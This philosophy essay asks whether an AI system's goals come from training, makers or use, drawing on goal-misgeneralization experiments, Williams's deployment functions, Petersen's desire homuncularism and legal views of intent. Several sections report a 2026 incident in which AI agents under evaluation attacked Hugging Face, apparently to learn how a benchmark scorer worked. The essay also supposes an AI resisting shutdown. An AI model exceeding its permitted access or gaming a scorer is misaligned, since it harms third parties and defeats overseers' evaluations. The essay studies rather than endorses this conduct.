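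A system's behaviour in new situations is better evidence of its goals. Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right, so its goal was apparently not to reach the wall either. However, the system also had a part called the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, and a coin made no noticeable difference to them. The same training had led the part that chooses actions to favour moving right, and the critic to favour reaching the wall. The researchers explain this by differences in which patterns each part learns most easily. Those tendencies help to determine what the system learns, but they cannot be inferred from the rewards alone.

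More varied training can favour one goal over another. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing the coin wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirmed the original result, and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could later find them anywhere. In such training, running to the end without the coin sometimes earns nothing, so the two laboratories would make different updates, and the agent's history would support "get the coin" over "go right".

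Variation in training helps distinguish between goals only if they sometimes require different behaviour during training. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its rewards had supported "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing" equally. A whole-organism theorist can say that the agent seeks yellow things because it is disposed to do so, but a theorist who relies only on its rewards has no reason to choose colour over shape.

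## Do an artificial system's goals come from its training, its makers or its use?

Suppose a company trains a language model only to predict how text continues, and a library then uses the model to answer visitors' factual questions. A visitor asks whether you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. You can't, but many people have written that you can, and the model answers yes. Whether it has failed depends on what it is for, and its training, its makers and its use suggest different answers.

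| Source of purpose | What the model is for | Is "yes" a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Predicting how text continues | No, if such passages usually continue this way |
| Makers | Drafting emails, say, if that is what the company had in mind | Not by this standard, which covers only emails |
| Use | Giving visitors correct information | Yes |

Further training that favoured accurate answers would bring the first row closer to the last. But the two rows can always diverge again, because people can find new uses for a finished model.

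In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that an AI system's goals come from the people who design it. For example, a program that monitors people's mental health may overestimate the risk of self-harm when it is unsure. To explain why this is a sensible way to err, we need to know that its designers want people to seek help, as well as how the program works. Popa counts any goals the program sets itself, such as getting a particular user to ring a helpline, as sub-goals of the human ones. Popa would say the same of artificial organisms that could reproduce, because their reproduction would only serve somebody's research project. This is persuasive where the designers chose the goal, but the library's model now has a job that its designers never considered.

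### Deployment functions

The philosopher Iwan Williams counts the purposes of makers and users alike. He sets out his view in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a talk on the ESPP (2026) programme, from the conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. An etiological function is one that a thing gets from its history, as a heart does from selection. Williams wants to explain what a network's internal states represent by functions of another kind, which he defines roughly like this:

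A system has the deployment function of doing $X$ if someone designs, deploys or uses it to do $X$. A component has the deployment function of doing $F$ if doing $F$ is how it contributes to a deployment function of the system.

The library's chatbot therefore has the function of answering factual questions, whatever its training favoured. If a pattern of activity inside the chatbot helps it answer questions about landmarks by carrying information about which city a landmark is in, then carrying that information is the pattern's function. If the pattern leads the chatbot to say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the pattern misrepresents the tower.

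Nobody at the library or the company knows this pattern exists. As Williams reports, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque neural networks can't get functions from anyone's intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. A clockmaker, by contrast, puts in each wheel to do a particular job.

Williams replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The minerals help it survive by forming the plates, so Williams says that forming them is the minerals' function. Hurshman could answer that the Romans intended only the durability, and that the plates merely cause it.

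Williams thinks calling this a function does add something. The concrete is supposed to last, so minerals that fail to form plates are malfunctioning, not just doing something different. He sets three requirements for a theory of functions in AI. It must allow for malfunction, which he thinks Cummins's notion of a function, as a contribution to some capacity, doesn't do. It must also allow for misrepresentation, as in the case of the Eiffel Tower, and the functions must be relevant to what researchers are trying to explain. People who study the insides of networks usually want to predict failures, correct them and make models more useful. For this they need to know how a component contributes to the model's present task, which may differ from what training favoured. Williams accepts that functions from training meet the first two requirements but denies that they meet the third.

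Williams's definition has trouble with a component that never works. In a bad batch of concrete, the plates might not form, and the minerals would then contribute nothing. By the definition, they would have no function, so they could not malfunction. Williams mentions a component's "characteristic contribution", so perhaps he would compare the bad batch with good ones. But a component may exist in only one network, and then the standard would have to come from how it worked earlier, which is part of its history.

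Predicting failures can also require knowing a system's history. In the coin experiment, an agent ran past the coin its makers wanted it to collect. Nobody could have predicted this from what the agent was for, but someone who knew where the coins had been during training might have.

Deployment functions also change too easily to be goals. If a novelist uses the library's chatbot to invent convincing falsehoods, the chatbot acquires that function although nothing inside it has changed. Tools can acquire functions this way, but a dog doesn't acquire the goal of introducing people when its owner keeps it mainly to meet other dog owners. Williams can accept this because he uses deployment functions to explain representation, and a pattern that carries information about landmarks could help with both the library's task and the novelist's.

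### When a system does what nobody wanted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can exploit software flaws and uses an automated scorer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing the answers. This statement has the form of an everyday attribution because it explains the agents' actions by a motive.

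Attacking Hugging Face served none of OpenAI's purposes in making or using the agents, so it wasn't one of the agents' deployment functions. Williams's account implies that something went wrong, but not why it went wrong in this way, which the motive is supposed to explain.

Williams could reply that he is explaining what the agents' internal states represent, not what moved the agents. A state might represent a computer network because it helps with legitimate tasks, and keep that content when an agent uses it for something else, just as a tourist map still shows the streets when a burglar uses it. This reply works for any state that also had a legitimate use. But on this account, a state that helped an agent only to deceive the scorer would have no deployment function and so would represent nothing, even though safety researchers would most want to find and interpret states of that kind.

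On Popa's view, understanding the scorer would be a sub-goal of passing the test, which explains how the motive is linked to the task. But it is odd to say that this sub-goal belongs to OpenAI, because OpenAI was using the test to find out what its agents could do, and an agent that deceives the scorer defeats that purpose.

Training offers a better explanation. If it rewarded high scores however an agent obtained them, then states that helped raise scores could have acquired the function of raising them, even if nobody wanted this. Finding out how a scorer works might be one way to perform that function. This is only a hypothesis about these agents, because METR's investigation covered the days around the attack and not earlier incidents in training. Still, it shows how the library's chatbot could have a goal from training and fail by the standard of its use.

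### Does the system care about anything?

A hammer's purpose is to serve the carpenter, and the hammer gains nothing from driving nails. The philosopher Steve Petersen distinguishes purposes of this kind from those a thing has for itself. In the *Dialogue on what it means for something to have a function*, he calls the hammer a tool and not part of the carpenter, but says he doesn't know where to draw the line between the two. After all, some philosophers hold that a person's mind can extend into things outside the body, such as a notebook. Another participant suggests that a thing with purposes for itself uses a significant part of its decision-making power to preserve itself.

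The functions an artificial system gets from its deployment are clearly purposes for others. Petersen thinks the goals it gets from training may be too. His example, in the Manifund funding proposal *Teleology, agential risks, and AI well-being*, is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo is very good at winning but doesn't seem to "give a damn" about it.

*Desire homuncularism* sets out Petersen's theory of what AlphaGo lacks. On this theory, a system with complex desires must consist of parts with simpler desires. This resembles Lycan's picture of the mind as an institution, except that the parts must have desires as well as do a job. Petersen takes the idea from Daniel Dennett's late work and from Terrence Deacon, who starts from physical processes that bring themselves to an end. Two such processes can slow each other down, so that both last longer. The resulting system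 keeps going through the work of its parts, unlike a hard rock, which lasts only because it passively resists change.

Petersen argues for the theory by comparing a corporation with a volunteer club. A corporation still seeks profit after replacing an employee, but a club's aims shift as members join or leave, because they are a compromise between what the members want. The club is also harder to fool. False figures in a spreadsheet could satisfy the corporation's aim, but to fool a club of walkers and birdwatchers you would have to deceive each member about something different. Petersen concludes that the club's aims are more firmly tied to the real world.

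By this standard, language models may have rich representations of the world and care about nothing in it. He thinks this bears on their moral status, since a system that cares about things plausibly has interests. He also thinks it bears on safety, because a system that is indifferent to its goals should be easier to shut down than one that has something at stake and is more likely to fight for them.

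The example of the corporation casts doubt on the claim about safety. A corporation may fight hard against a law that would close it, even if none of its employees care about its profits, because closing would end the profits. An indifferent AI system could resist being shut down for the same reason. The theory is also stricter than everyday speech about what counts as wanting. People say that a chess program wants to exchange queens without supposing that anything matters to the program. If Petersen is right, such remarks can still correctly describe what the program is trying to do, though "want" means less in them than when we say that a child wants its mother.

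A system can have a standard of its own in weaker ways. *Autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* points to mechanisms that compensate for disturbances. If a device keeps adjusting itself to track the same thing, it is broken or fooled when it loses track of that thing, even if nobody designed it. Like Capraru's homestates, such mechanisms give a device a standard without requiring it to care about anything.

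### Which thing has the goal?

An animal's body carries out its actions, persists between them, and was shaped by selection on its ancestors. A whole-organism account of an artificial system needs an equivalent of this body, and there are several candidates.

Training adjusts the model's weights, but weights stored on a disk do nothing. When the library opens, it may run fifty copies of the model at once, each in its own conversation, and each copy stops running when its visitor leaves. Someone could also build a lasting agent by combining the model with software that lets it search the web, run programs and keep notes from one day to the next. Visitors meet a character in the text, perhaps a patient librarian called Ada.

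Popa adopts three conditions for a minimal kind of agency from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009). A system must be distinguishable from its surroundings, do something by itself in them, and do so according to a goal or norm. The stored weights fail the second condition. A running instance could meet all three, but only briefly. The agent with its tools seems the closest to an organism, because it acts on its surroundings and can pursue a goal for weeks. But Petersen's uncertainty about the carpenter also applies to this agent. The notes that it writes and later relies on seem to be part of it, while a public website that it reads does not, and a search engine could count either way.

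The weights still matter because every instance depends on them for its capacities. They are a little like the hoverfly's inherited mechanism, which gives a male a particular turn to make only when he sees a female. Similarly, an instance might acquire the purpose of finding out when the Great Wall was built only when a visitor asks. If training gave the weights a general function of answering questions, this particular purpose would be a derived function that belongs to the instance.

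To predict how a passage continues, it helps to know what kind of person wrote it. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that language models infer properties of the likely author, such as beliefs and goals, and that the resulting representations shape the text much as an author's intentions would. If so, a model might say that you can see the Great Wall from the Moon because the conversation so far resembles the writing of someone who believes it. The same model might answer correctly in a conversation that resembles an astronomer's. It would then be misleading to say that the model believes the myth, because the belief would belong to an author that the model represents, in the way that ambition belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor playing him.

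But an actor playing Macbeth doesn't kill anyone. If Ada can delete files and the text describes Ada as wanting to delete yours, they may really disappear. People will then reasonably say that the agent wanted to delete them, whatever the model was representing.

About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had been running ExploitGym on several models, so METR's statement about the attack doesn't concern a single instance or set of weights. METR's records of reasoning come from individual runs. The statement is therefore probably a summary of many agents' motives, as when someone says that a crowd wanted to get into a stadium, though some people in it may have wanted something else.

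### Looking inside and judging conduct

An intention to put beer in the fridge, like Anscombe's shopping list, is supposed to change things, not describe them. Williams uses this example in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* to explain what the interviewer calls an intention's directive function. The discussion also covers planning and commitment, which Bratman emphasised. According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, he compares two kinds of representation in language models with five properties that philosophers have associated with intentions. He finds that the representations resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ones. Williams suspects there is no clean yes-or-no answer to whether language models have intentions, because intentions may have a cluster of features that can each be present to different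 degrees.

He illustrates the method with research on beliefs. Statements that a model is likely to treat as false produce different internal activity from true ones. By altering this activity, researchers can make the model respond as if Paris were not the capital of France. To find an intention, they would need to identify an internal state that represents something the model is going to do and show that altering the state changes what it does. For commitment, the state would also have to persist when other options come up.

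Anyone who accepts Williams's theory of deployment functions has to explain where directive functions come from. One reason Williams gives for studying the question is the worry that AI systems may have hidden intentions that conflict with everyone's interests. But if an intention's directive function were a deployment function, a system could only have intentions that served some purpose of its makers or users. So the directive function must come from something else, such as training, or "directive" must just describe what the state causes.

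*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* examines a similar method, which lists the characteristic functions of beliefs, desires and intentions and then checks which list an internal state fits. It argues that this method also needs evidence about behaviour. For instance, a state that separates true from false statements in short test sentences might not separate them in a long conversation with a library visitor.

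Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a language model's outputs could have literal meanings only if certain kinds of intentions lay behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have intentions of those kinds. If they are right, the "yes" of the library's chatbot means nothing, so the chatbot has never answered a question. Williams's mixed result doesn't refute this, since a state could resemble an intention in many ways and still not be of the right kind. But visitors learn facts from the chatbot, and anyone who calls its outputs meaningless has to explain how.

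Courts attribute intentions without examining brains. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man claimed he was joking when he signed an agreement to sell his farm. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to believe he was serious. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay use such cases to argue that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, not a description of someone's mind. Criminal courts usually infer intent from circumstances, and they can convict corporations, which have no minds. Courts can also enforce a contract that a program makes without human review, and Gervais and Nay locate the required intent in the decision to deploy the program. Williams likewise treats the decision to deploy a system as one source of its purpose.

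One proposal is for courts to weigh a set of factors when deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The people behind the system would be responsible, and the system would not become a legal person. Its proponents ran two experiments to find out whether AI agents behave in ways that matter to the law. One tested whether agents kept to an objective through a series of failures, and the other tested whether agents devised negotiating strategies that nobody had programmed. They report evidence of both.

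We would also expect a committed agent to keep to an objective through failures, so the experiments are relevant to Williams's question too. But a court's verdict can't settle what a system intended, because a court could treat the same conduct as intentional in a contract dispute and not in a criminal trial, where it would be deciding something different. For the same reason, the legal approach works well for systems that do what nobody wanted. The law already binds people to some acts of their agents that they neither foresaw nor wanted, so a court could decide who should pay for an attack without first deciding what motivated it.

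### Evidence for the agents' motive

METR had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts that included their recorded reasoning, the text a model generates as it works out what to do. The investigators couldn't read all of this, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They describe those agents as often unreliable, so they were right to use the word "seemed" in their statement.

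Whether an agent's recorded reasoning is the right kind of evidence for its motive depends on what a motive is. If everyday attributions of motive describe conduct, the reasoning is part of that conduct, and investigators can check it against the rest. On a brain-centred account, the reasoning is at best indirect evidence, because internal states that it doesn't reflect might control what the model does. To confirm the motive, investigators would have to find an internal state that represents learning how the scorer works as a goal, then alter that state and see whether the agent still joins the attack.

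If a system's goals come from its training, the important evidence is what training rewarded. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. But even complete records might not identify the motive, because, as in the coin experiment, the rewards could fit "find out how the scorer works" and "get hold of the answers" equally well unless some training tasks required different behaviour for each goal.

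OpenAI's plans and instructions would be easier to interpret, but they could show only that the attack went against what the company wanted. Petersen would need evidence about whether the agents are made of parts that themselves have something at stake, and transcripts can't provide that.

A whole-organism theorist would want to know what the agents would do in other circumstances, and METR also thinks investigations should cover this. Researchers could put copies of the agents in a simulation and give some a full description of the scorer but no answers, and others the answers but no description. If METR is right about the motive, the second group should be much more likely to attack. At least one of the models was internal to OpenAI, so nobody outside the company could run the whole experiment without its help.
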